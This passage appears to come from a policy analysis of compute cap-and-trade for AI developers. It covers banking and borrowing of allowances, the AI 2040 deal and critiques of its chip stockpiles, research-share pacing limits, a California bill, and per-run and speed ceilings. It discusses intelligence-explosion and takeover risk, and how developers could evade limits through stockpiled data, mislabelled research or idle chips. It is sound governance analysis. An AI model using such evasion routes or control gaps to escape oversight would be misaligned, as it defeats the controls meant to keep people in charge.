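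If the developer had instead failed, the regulator could still have kept total use within the cap, provided it had cancelled the future allowances when it made the loan. The borrower would bear the loss if the regulator had promised it those allowances, but if the regulator had planned to auction them, the loss would fall on other developers, who would have fewer to buy. The failed company's creditors could meanwhile sell the model it had trained with the borrowed allowances.

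Forgiving one large debt could also lead other developers to use more compute. Developers would expect the regulator to cancel the next debt too, so they would borrow more. Those with saved allowances would expect a looser cap to make them less valuable, so they would use them sooner. South Korea's ban on borrowing across phases reduces this risk, because no firm can have debts when the government sets the next cap.

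### Small loans for mistakes and overruns

The case for letting developers borrow a few percent is stronger. A developer cannot predict exactly how much compute a run will use, and auditors may later disagree with its count. If auditors estimate that its chips ran at 42 percent of top speed rather than 40, the total rises by 5 percent. Even a developer that planned carefully could discover after the year ended that it was short of allowances, and the few rivals it could buy from might refuse to sell or ask for an extreme price.

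Emissions markets already have something close to borrowing. In the summer smog market, plants that ran short lost three of the next year's allowances for each one they lacked, which amounted to a compulsory loan.

A compute regulator could let each developer borrow up to 5 percent of its allocation and deduct two allowances from the next year's allocation for each one borrowed. A developer with 100 allowances that used 104 would receive 92 the next year. The overrun would therefore reduce the amount it could use over the two years from 200 units to 196. The limit should depend on the developer's allocation, because a limit based on use, like South Korea's, permits a larger loan for a larger overrun. To stop a developer from treating the extra 5 percent as part of its normal quota, the regulator could refuse it a second loan the following year.

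The loan would also limit what rivals could charge. If a developer expects allowances to cost $110 next year and the interest rate is 10 percent, borrowing one now and returning two next year would cost it $200 in today's money. It would not pay a rival more than $200 for an allowance it could borrow. A price ceiling would offer similar protection, but the regulator would have to issue allowances beyond the cap.

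A small stock of saved allowances would cover the same mistakes without any risk of default, so a market with banking has less need for loans. Loans would be most useful in the first year, before anyone has saved any allowances, or in a market where allowances expire. With a 5 percent limit, a developer with 100 allowances could never owe more than ten, which is too few to justify much lobbying.

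## Stockpiles of chips, data and algorithms under a cap: the dispute over AI 2040 and the pacing proposals

A developer that can neither save nor borrow allowances can still stockpile chips, training data and better algorithms for a later surge. Chips keep working for years, and data and algorithms are easy to store. In the US-China deal that *AI 2040* describes, the world builds so many chips that a breakdown of the deal could be more dangerous than never having made one. Other proposals limit the share of compute that companies use for research, but a company could prepare its training data before the limit took effect.

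### Permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments stop AI from rapidly improving its own software but let the number of chips keep growing. The countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they can monitor, and they limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year. The United States' cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. If a single training run could use all those chips, it would take roughly eight minutes to reach 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in early 2026.

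Later in the decade, countries in the scenario use compute cap-and-trade to slow growth to one doubling a year. This account comes from Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario.

Saved permits would matter less in this market than under a flat cap, because each year's quota is so much larger than the last. Suppose a country issues 1 million chip permits in the first year and four times as many each year after that, so the quotas are 1, 4, 16 and 64 million. Companies that saved every permit for three years would have 21 million extra in the fourth year, about a third of that year's quota. Under a flat cap, they would have three times the year's quota extra. In general,

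most that saved permits can add = this year's quota ÷ (yearly growth factor − 1).

If the quota doubles every year, saved permits could add at most one more full quota to the current year's. Chips are a bigger worry because they accumulate whether or not anyone saves permits.

A government that wanted to halt the growth of chips and robots would also find it hard to stop issuing permits, because most households would be living on the money they raise. At the scenario's price of about $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits are worth $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay every American the scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000. By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work.

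### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson makes the main objection to this growth in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. (Plan A is the scenario's name for its strategy.) Davidson's concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better at improving it further. The deal pauses software at the brink of such an explosion in about 2030, while chips go on accumulating. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

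speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold rises in compute).

If the deal collapses in 2033, after two tenfold rises, the explosion is 25 times faster than it would have been in 2030, so one that would have taken a year takes two weeks. If the deal collapses in 2040, after four tenfold rises, the explosion is about 600 times faster, and the same year shrinks to less than a day.

The arithmetic is correct, apart from some rounding. The scenario's compute grows about fivefold a year at first, which gives 126-fold growth in three years and a speed-up of 29. The figure for 2040 is much less certain, because the scenario allows for growth of between 26 and 100 percent a year after 2033. Davidson uses a rate near the middle. The slowest rate gives a speed-up of about 240 by 2040, and the fastest about 1,600.

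Most of the result depends on the factor of five. The table shows how long a year-long explosion would take with smaller factors.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Collapse in 2033 (100 times the compute) | Collapse in 2040 (10,000 times the compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |

Davidson took the factor from the AI Futures Project, so it is a fair basis for criticizing the project's plan. But nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the same factor may not apply across a 10,000-fold increase, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available. The calculation also uses the whole world's compute, whereas a country that broke the deal would have only its own. By Davidson's figures, the American share of world compute falls from 80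 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040. American compute would then have grown about 4,400-fold, giving a speed-up of 350.

Even with these corrections, the danger is large, and its size depends heavily on how many permits governments issue. If compute had only doubled each year from 2030, the world would have eight times as much in 2033, and an explosion would be about four times faster rather than 25 times.

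Algorithms accumulate too. Under the deal, companies must publish their AI research, and the participating countries decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones almost immediately.

Davidson thinks these stockpiles would also make the deal less stable. A single project that secretly started an intelligence explosion might have superintelligence within a week. Any government that feared a rival was about to do this would be tempted to go first, and during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

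### Destroying chips to enforce the deal

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says that if the deal failed, countries would race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. In the scenario, the deal is designed so that the new data centres would not survive a breakdown. The United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending encrypted messages. China puts its own in Canada under the same arrangement. If either side cheats, the other destroys its data centres, and the world returns to roughly the amount of compute it had before the deal.

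Forethought's article questions whether a government could act quickly enough. In 2033, a three-day delay would use up a fifth of a 15-day explosion. In 2040, the explosion could be over before anyone had confirmed a violation. The cheating country could also send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its new models and algorithms to safety before it lost the centres.

Davidson most doubts that a government would choose to act at all. If the United States cheated and China detected it, China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would destroy China's in return. Each country would still have a reserve of stored chips, about as many as it owned before the deal, and the American reserve would be ten times the size of China's. Since China had more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction, attacking would make its position in the race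 much worse.

The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against such destruction would be far greater. Davidson suggests having reliable AI systems carry out the attack automatically, which would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

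If Europe caught up as a third power, some of its data centres would have to be near the United States and some near China, so neither country could destroy all of them alone. China and Europe could then together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson instead leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. A regulator would issue no permits for new chips, so companies could not accumulate the means for a much faster explosion. The regulator could start issuing permits if the freeze proved too strict, whereas reversing a decision to allow chip growth would mean getting rid of chips that companies had already bought. Regulators in emissions markets faced the same difficulty, on a much smaller scale, when they wanted to cancel saved allowances.

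A freeze also has safety drawbacks. With a fixed amount of compute, developers would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Software is also easier to steal or leak than chips, so a hidden project could benefit from every improvement. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but argues for starting with the freeze, mainly because it is easier to reverse.

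Speed may also not be the main source of risk. If researchers steadily get better at making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, an explosion in 2033 would follow three more years of safety research than one in 2030. People and AI systems could also go slower than their chips allow. But governments racing each other after a broken deal would have strong reasons to hurry, and two weeks is very little time to apply what researchers had learned.

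Whether the deal is worthwhile despite the chips depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. The deal lowers the overall risk if

(chance it holds × risk if it holds) + (chance it collapses × risk after a collapse) < risk without a deal.

AI 2040 puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040 at around 50 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent without a deal and 2 percent if the deal holds, then the deal makes things worse if the risk after a collapse is above 18 percent. Someone more pessimistic might put the risk at 75 percent without a deal and 15 percent if it holds. In that case, the deal would lower the overall risk to 57.5 percent even if a collapse made catastrophe certain. Davidson makes the same point without these numbers, arguing that extra chips matter little to someone who already expects disaster but a great deal to someone who thinks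 a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Limits on the share of compute used for research

The AI Futures Project has since turned to rules that the United States could introduce alone. It published the first set in August 2026, in *How to pace the US frontier*. "Pacing" means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. The proposals would limit how companies divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and making their models more capable.

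| Proposal | Serving customers | Safety research | Making models more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | at least 70% | at least 25% | at most 5% |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | 80% | part of the other 20% | part of the other 20% |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | no fixed share | no fixed share | at most 15% |

In the August proposal, companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. The project still assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

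Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. In their example, a company without a limit devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities. If its total compute grows fourfold in a year, 15 percent of the new total equals 60 percent of the old one, so the company would soon be doing nearly as much capabilities research as before. Limiting only the share therefore cannot hold research down for long while companies keep buying chips.

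Such a limit, like the share limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, gives a company no allowance to save. The chips that serve customers still act as a reserve, because the company could switch them to research on the day the limit ended. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this happened after a year in which the company's compute had grown fourfold, an intelligence explosion would be about 2.6 times faster than one before the limit, compared with 25 times if the *AI 2040* deal collapsed in 2033. This helps explain why the project considers destroying chips less important for domestic rules, which it expects to provide at most a year or so of extra time before China catches up.

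A company could also loosen a 15 percent limit by adding cheap compute to the total. If it performs 100 units of computation a year, it can use 15 for capabilities. If the total includes idle chips, adding old ones that could perform another 100 units raises the limit to 30, even if the company never switches them on. Larsen and Dean propose that companies report idle compute separately, so a regulator could leave it out of the total. The August proposal's minimum for serving customers avoids the problem because idle chips are not used to serve customers.

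### Training data as stored compute

Developers can also move compute from one year to another by storing data. Generating training data with models can take a great deal of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, and a developer can keep much of the data until it needs it.

The August proposal warns that companies might generate data early for later use, and describes this as one of the biggest weaknesses of a complete pause, in which companies would spend all their compute on customers. To keep companies from getting around the limits once they apply, AI Futures Project would have them agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Neither promise covers data a company generated itself before the limits began.

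Larsen and Dean count generating and filtering data as capabilities research, which prevents a company from building up an unlimited supply of data while the limit is in force. Their rule does not restrict data generated before the limit takes effect. Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation a year and may use 15 of them for capabilities research. Its next model needs 12 units to generate data and 15 to train. If the company starts after the limit takes effect, it needs 27 units, which takes about 22 months. If it generates the data beforehand, it needs only 15 units and finishes in 12 months. A government that announced the limit a year in advance would give every company time to do this.

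A regulator could instead count the compute behind the data when a company trains on it. The 27 units would then count against the example company no matter when it had generated the data, so it would gain nothing by starting early. The regulator would need reliable records of where each dataset came from. Larsen and Dean's proposed logs would record the data that each research job uses and whether a model's answers are later used for training. However, a company could not easily reconstruct such records for data it made years earlier.

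The same method would work for customer conversations. Larsen and Dean would count the compute used to answer a customer as capabilities research if the company trains on that answer. But a company might save answers from 2027 and decide only in 2028 to train on them. If the answers took 10 units of compute to produce, counting them in 2028 would use up two-thirds of that year's 15 units. If they were not counted, the company could stockpile training data from all its customer service without using any of its allowance.

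Stored data does lose value. A model two generations old may produce data too poor to improve a new one, and some forms of reinforcement learning need fresh attempts from the model in training. Stored data is therefore less dependable than a banked allowance. But a regulator knows exactly how many allowances each firm has banked and may have no idea how much data the firm has stored.

Better algorithms are even harder to measure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang" if a government delays training runs but lets research continue. Companies would collect improvements they could not yet use, then apply them all at once when the government approved a run. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a run delayed by 18 months would get four times as much effective compute from the same number of FLOP.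 Lifland therefore wants to limit the compute for research as well as for training. People would still find some improvements without much compute, and according to the August proposal, such progress would continue even during a complete pause.

Some proposals would apply a limit only once AI reached a certain level. IFP, a think tank, suggests moving resources away from automated AI research if it crosses a threshold for severe risk. Such a rule avoids slowing research unnecessarily, but companies that saw the threshold approaching would have good reason to generate data and run their most expensive experiments before the limit applied.

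### How long the averaging period should be

A share limit also has to apply over some period, within which a company can concentrate its research. The table shows how long a company could spend all its compute on capabilities and still average 15 percent. If the periods don't overlap, it could do this at the end of one period and continue at the start of the next, as firms in an emissions market could do around New Year.

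| Averaging period | Days of full-scale research in one period | Longest burst across two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2 | 4 days |
| One month | 4.5 | 9 days |
| Three months | 14 | 27 days |
| One year | 55 | 110 days |

Few companies would turn away all their customers for eight weeks, though one that expected a decisive lead might. The burst would let the company finish a run much sooner than if it spread the same compute over the whole year, which matters if the limit is meant to give others time to react. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies report their compute use every two weeks. If the 15 percent limit applied to each two-week period, bursts would be short. A rolling two-week average would also prevent a company from combining the bursts from two consecutive periods.

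The regulator should add up the year's hours of computation before calculating the share used for capabilities research. Suppose the limit is 15 percent, and a growing company performs 100 units of computation in the first half of the year and 300 in the second. Applied to the year's total, the limit allows 60 units of capabilities research. If the regulator instead averages the two half-year percentages, the company can do no capabilities research in the first half and use 30 percent of its computation for it in the second. That comes to 90 units, 30 more than the limit on the total would allow.

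No averaging rule works if the figures are wrong. Larsen and Dean are especially worried about companies that use outside compute or label capabilities research as something else. They propose that an independent auditor check the reports and that companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects they did not count as capabilities research. They think stronger measures could keep the error around 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent.

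### California's proposed limit

A California bill would write a share limit into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026, with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large AI developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

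The bill would also limit the share of compute that companies use for AI systems that build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months. The office could also require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. Before taking any of these steps, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving AI companies but did not name them.

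The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and its session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. The bill has some support from the state's leaders. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap how much AI systems design their own successors, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

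Neither Data Governance Signal nor Focal News mentions any way to trade or save an unused share. But if the law took effect in January 2028, the five companies would have had more than a year to generate data beforehand. The quarterly reviews could cause smaller rushes, since a company that expected a stricter limit in April would do as much research as it could in March.

Shortening the waiting period could produce a sudden jump. The August proposal suggests that companies wait nine months before using a new model for research. If the state cut the wait to three months, a company could switch overnight to a model six months newer than its current one. Shortening the wait by one month each quarter would spread the change over a year and a half.

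## One compute market tested under each rule

Saved allowances, spare chips and better algorithms would each let a developer do more in a single year. To see how much more, suppose a regulator gives each of five developers of large models allowances for 10^27 FLOP of training a year. If 10^27 FLOP is one unit, the cap for the whole market is 5 units a year.

A unit is close to what the largest training runs use today. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half a unit, according to the research institute Epoch AI. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 units. Each developer could therefore train one model of roughly that size a year, but would have no compute left for experiments.

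### The largest run one developer could do

A developer that neither trades nor saves can use 1 unit a year. If it buys all its rivals' allowances for one year, it can use 5. If it saves alone for three years, it can use 4 units in the fourth year, or 8 if it also buys its rivals' allowances for that year. If all five developers save for three years and four of them then sell all their allowances to the fifth, the fifth can use 20 units in the fourth year.

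The last case is extreme because four companies would have to stop training for three years and then give up their saved allowances, whereas a developer can save its own without anyone's agreement. But a merger or a national AI project could have the same result, and a regulator that fears one very large run has to plan for the worst case.

The LessWrong post's forecast is for a run of 20 units in 2028 if nobody caps compute. If the market opened in 2027 and the developers saved allowances until 2030, the cap would delay a run of that size by two years without preventing it.

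### The fourth year under each rule

Suppose all five developers save for three years. With free banking, they start the fourth year with 15 units and receive 5 more. The table shows the most they could use that year under each rule.

| Rule | Most use in year 4 (units) |
|---|---|
| Hard price ceiling | no limit |
| Free banking | 20 |
| Reserve that withholds 24% of the bank every year | 13.9 |
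| Flow control | 12.75 |
| Three-for-one surrender above 121% of the quota | 10.7 |
| Bank cut to 21% of the next quota | 6.05 |
| Expiry, with loans of 5% | 5.25 |
| Expiry | 5 |

Under flow control with the northeastern states' numbers, 0.5 of the 15 saved units count in full and the other 14.5 count for half, so the total is 0.5 + 7.25 + 5 = 12.75.

The reserve figure does not account for the EU's thresholds. Nobody trains in the first three years, so the bank keeps growing and the regulator cuts the number of units it issues each year from 5 to 3.8, then 2.9, then 2.2.

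If only one developer saved allowances, the reserve would barely affect it. The developer would have 3.7 units in the fourth year instead of 4, because the regulator would take four-fifths of the withheld allowances from the developer's rivals. Flow control would leave it with 2.75.

Small loans add little to the amount one developer could use. Under the expiry rule, if developers cannot sell the allowances they borrow, a developer that bought all the other allowances on the market could use only 5.05 units.

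Under a hard price ceiling, only money and chips limit how much computation a developer can use. Suppose the ceiling is $1.4 billion a unit, about the cost of renting the chips to use one. A developer with only its own quota would pay about $27 billion for 19 extra allowances and $28 billion for the computation, or $55 billion in total. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At that rate, $55 billion is about 16 months of spending. If the company's spending quadruples again, the same amount will cover about four months.

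A soft ceiling adds only as much as its reserve holds. With half a unit in the reserve each year, the total under free banking rises from 20 units to 22, or to 20.5 if developers must use reserve allowances in the year they buy them. A price floor makes no difference in the fourth year, since everybody wants allowances by then.

A holding limit restricts the largest run more than total use. Suppose no developer may own more than 2 units at a time, and each must own all the allowances for a run before starting it, so no run can exceed 2 units. The five developers can together save 10 units, and they can use 15 in the fourth year if they use some of their savings before the new allowances arrive. One developer could still use most of the 15 by buying 2 more units after each run. Eight runs on the same model would produce a 15-unit model, so the regulator would have to add up all the training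 each model received.

### Whether developers have enough chips

A developer also needs chips to use its allowances. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so

H100s needed = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training).

Using one unit in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, and using 20 units takes about 5.8 million. The table compares these numbers with the chips each developer had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last two columns assume that the developer uses every chip for one run.

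| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Days for 1 unit | Days for 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17 | 332 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 18 | 366 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 24 | 486 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 29 | 581 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 47 | 941 |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 5 | 94 |

The chip counts are rough; Epoch AI's range for DeepMind, for example, is about 1 million to 2.5 million. But even SpaceXAI could have used its annual quota in under seven weeks, so a shortage of chips would not have stopped any of the five from exceeding its quota. A shortage would have restricted a 20-unit run, which only OpenAI and perhaps DeepMind could have finished alone within a year.

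The 5.8 million figure also depends on the 100-day deadline. A run that lasts all year needs only 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles a chip's speed, which would cut the requirement for a year-long run to about 800,000 H100s.

The number of chips is also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found signs of similar growth in 2026. Growth at that rate would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to complete the 20-unit run in 100 days.

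The world's chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were already running. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A regulator could therefore rely on a shortage of chips for a year or two at most.

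### Switching chips from customers to training

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. The research half could perform about 11 units of computation in a year, or 11 times the quota. Under the cap, OpenAI could not use most of the research chips for training and would probably use them to serve more customers. They would still be available for a surge in the fourth year.

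The main cost of switching them back would be lost sales. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, so turning away every customer for 100 days would have cost it about $12 billion. A company could lose much less by slowing its service or dropping its least profitable customers.

Location is a more practical obstacle. A large run works best on chips with fast connections to each other, and the largest known data centre has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. The 100-day run would need eight sites of that size. Developers can spread training over several sites, though this is harder. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site could hold all 5.8 million in less than two years.

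Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are well suited to the chips that serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score highest, and producing answers is the same work as serving customers. Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on this kind of computation. A developer could produce the answers on these chips at many sites and update the model at one large site.

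Developers do not control all the chips that serve their customers. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Epoch AI estimates that including this would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI could not simply take those chips for training.

But developers can rent from each other. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a rival. In the hypothetical market, the four developers that sold their allowances would have research chips but no right to train on them, so they would have good reason to rent them to the buyer. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, their research chips alone could finish the 20-unit run in about 190 days, without taking any chips away from customers.

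### Algorithmic progress and a falling cap

In the calculations so far, a FLOP in the fourth year counts the same as one in the first. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a FLOP in the fourth year achieves as much as 27 in the first. Under a flat cap, the market's ordinary quota of 5 units would be worth 135 first-year units of effective compute, even if nobody had saved any allowances.

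A regulator that wanted to hold effective compute steady would have to cut the cap threefold every year. The market would get 5 units in the first year, then 1.67, 0.56 and 0.19. Saved allowances undo these cuts. Measured in fourth-year quotas, the three earlier years' allowances are worth 27, 9 and 3, so with the fourth year's own quota the developers have 40 annual quotas to use at once. In general, after n years of saving,

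quotas available = (g^(n+1) − 1) ÷ (g − 1),

where g is the factor by which the cap falls each year. The next table uses three years of saving.

| Yearly fall in the cap | Annual quotas available in year 4 | Total FLOP (units) | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 5.8 million |
| 2-fold | 15 | 9.4 | 2.7 million |
| 3-fold | 40 | 7.4 | 2.1 million |
| 6-fold | 259 | 6.0 | 1.7 million |
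| 10-fold | 1,111 | 5.6 | 1.6 million |

The faster the cap falls, the larger the surge is compared with the annual quota and the fewer chips it needs. Under a threefold cut, a developer that saved alone would have about 1.5 units in the fourth year, when its new quota would be only 0.04. Using them in 100 days would take about 430,000 H100s, and all five developers already had more than that in 2025.

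Most of the rules that discourage saving also work less well under a falling cap. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year, a reserve that withholds 24 percent of the bank would let developers use 29.5 times that year's quota in the fourth year, because it can only withhold new allowances and would soon have none left. Flow control would allow 20.6 times the quota, and three-for-one surrender 14.1 times. If saved allowances also lost two-thirds of their FLOP each year, developers could use 4 times the quota. Cutting the bank to 21 percent of the next quota would still limit them to 1.21 times the quota.

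### How fast algorithms improve

The compute needed for a given level of AI performance is commonly estimated to fall threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. In one, this requirement halved every 8.4 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Another, based on falling prices for open-weight models, gives 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold progress to show how quickly a limit on chips could go out of date. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

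Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for better data and training after a model's initial run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how little compute later models need to match earlier ones and estimates a far faster rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold.

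The size of the surge, measured in annual quotas, depends on how fast the regulator cuts the cap, not on how fast algorithms actually improve. A wrong estimate of algorithmic progress changes how much effective compute each quota provides. If the regulator cuts the cap threefold a year but efficiency rises tenfold, an ordinary fourth-year quota provides 37 times as much effective compute as a first-year one. If efficiency only doubles each year, it provides 70 percent less. In both cases, developers that save can still use 40 quotas at once.

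Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a falling cap, because some of the most important advances help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that in a run of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced. In a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. Developers limited to small runs would miss part of such gains, but a developer that combined 40 quotas in one run would get them in full, so the surge could be worth more than 40 separate runs. The evidence at large scale is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

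### Ceilings on a single run

A per-run ceiling prevents a giant run whether a developer saves its allowances or buys them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very strict ceiling. Its draft treaty, written at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of a unit. Several models already exceed that level, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

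The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of finished models, including any model older than the treaty. Without this lower ceiling, a developer could keep improving a model that had already used a full unit, with runs of 10^24 FLOP. The draft also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as a full operation, so developers cannot avoid the ceiling by using less precise numbers.

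*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is exactly one unit. The limit applies to all the computation that goes into any output of a model, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting training into several runs.

Neither ceiling by itself limits how many runs a developer can do. With 20 units of allowances, a developer could do 20 runs at Aguirre's limit or 20,000 at the draft treaty's, though the treaty's inspectors could refuse to approve them. A per-run ceiling makes a surge easier in one respect. Each one-unit run needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days, which fit in one large data centre, so the developer does not have to connect eight sites.

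Many runs at once could greatly speed up progress. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. A developer with 20,000 permitted runs could test thousands of new training methods and use the best ones in its next model. Twenty units would be enough for 200 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a single year, while Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that size worldwide by the start of 2027.

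A developer could also try to combine the results of many runs. It might merge several models into one, or use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of older ones. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and needed 3 percent of its training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters unless a specific exception applies. If a regulator also counted the compute used to train the older models, a model distilled from 20 one-unit models would be far above Aguirre's limit.

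The ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, partly because progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. In an emergency, their treaty body could immediately lower the ceiling for 30 days. The United States and China would then have to agree to keep the change.

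Saving allowances doesn't help a developer avoid a falling ceiling, because each run is subject to the ceiling in force when it takes place. Suppose both the cap and a one-unit ceiling on each run fall threefold a year. In the fourth year, no run could exceed 0.04 units, but developers with three years of savings could do 200 runs of that size instead of 5.

### Limits on speed

A regulator could also limit how fast a developer computes. Aguirre would cap the speed at which any AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 250,000 H100s, to keep finished models from thinking too fast for people to control. If the same cap applied to training, a one-unit run would take 116 days and a 20-unit run more than six years, so developers would gain little by saving allowances for a giant run.

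To restrict the pace of training, a speed limit would have to cover everything a developer trains, because a limit on each run would still permit many runs at once. If the limit were 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 160,000 H100s, a developer could use at most 2 units a year, however many it had saved, and the whole market could use at most 10.

Such a limit is easier to check than a count of FLOP, because inspectors can see how many chips a developer is using. The draft treaty relies on this outside monitored facilities, where it would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or half that with 8-bit numbers. However, they could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in 18 days, so small violations would remain possible.

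Chips could also enforce the limits. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which restricts the size of a cluster, and chips that stop working after a set amount of computation unless the regulator renews their licence. In a compute market, the regulator could renew a licence only when the developer surrendered more allowances. If the regulator renewed licences monthly and capped the computation allowed each month, a developer could not use three years of saved allowances in a few weeks.

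### The rules against the three purposes of a cap

| Rule | If the aim is to limit total use | If the aim is to limit the largest run | If the aim is to limit pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Works | Fails: 5 units through trade | Works |
| Free banking | Works | Fails: 20 units | Fails: 4 times the quota |
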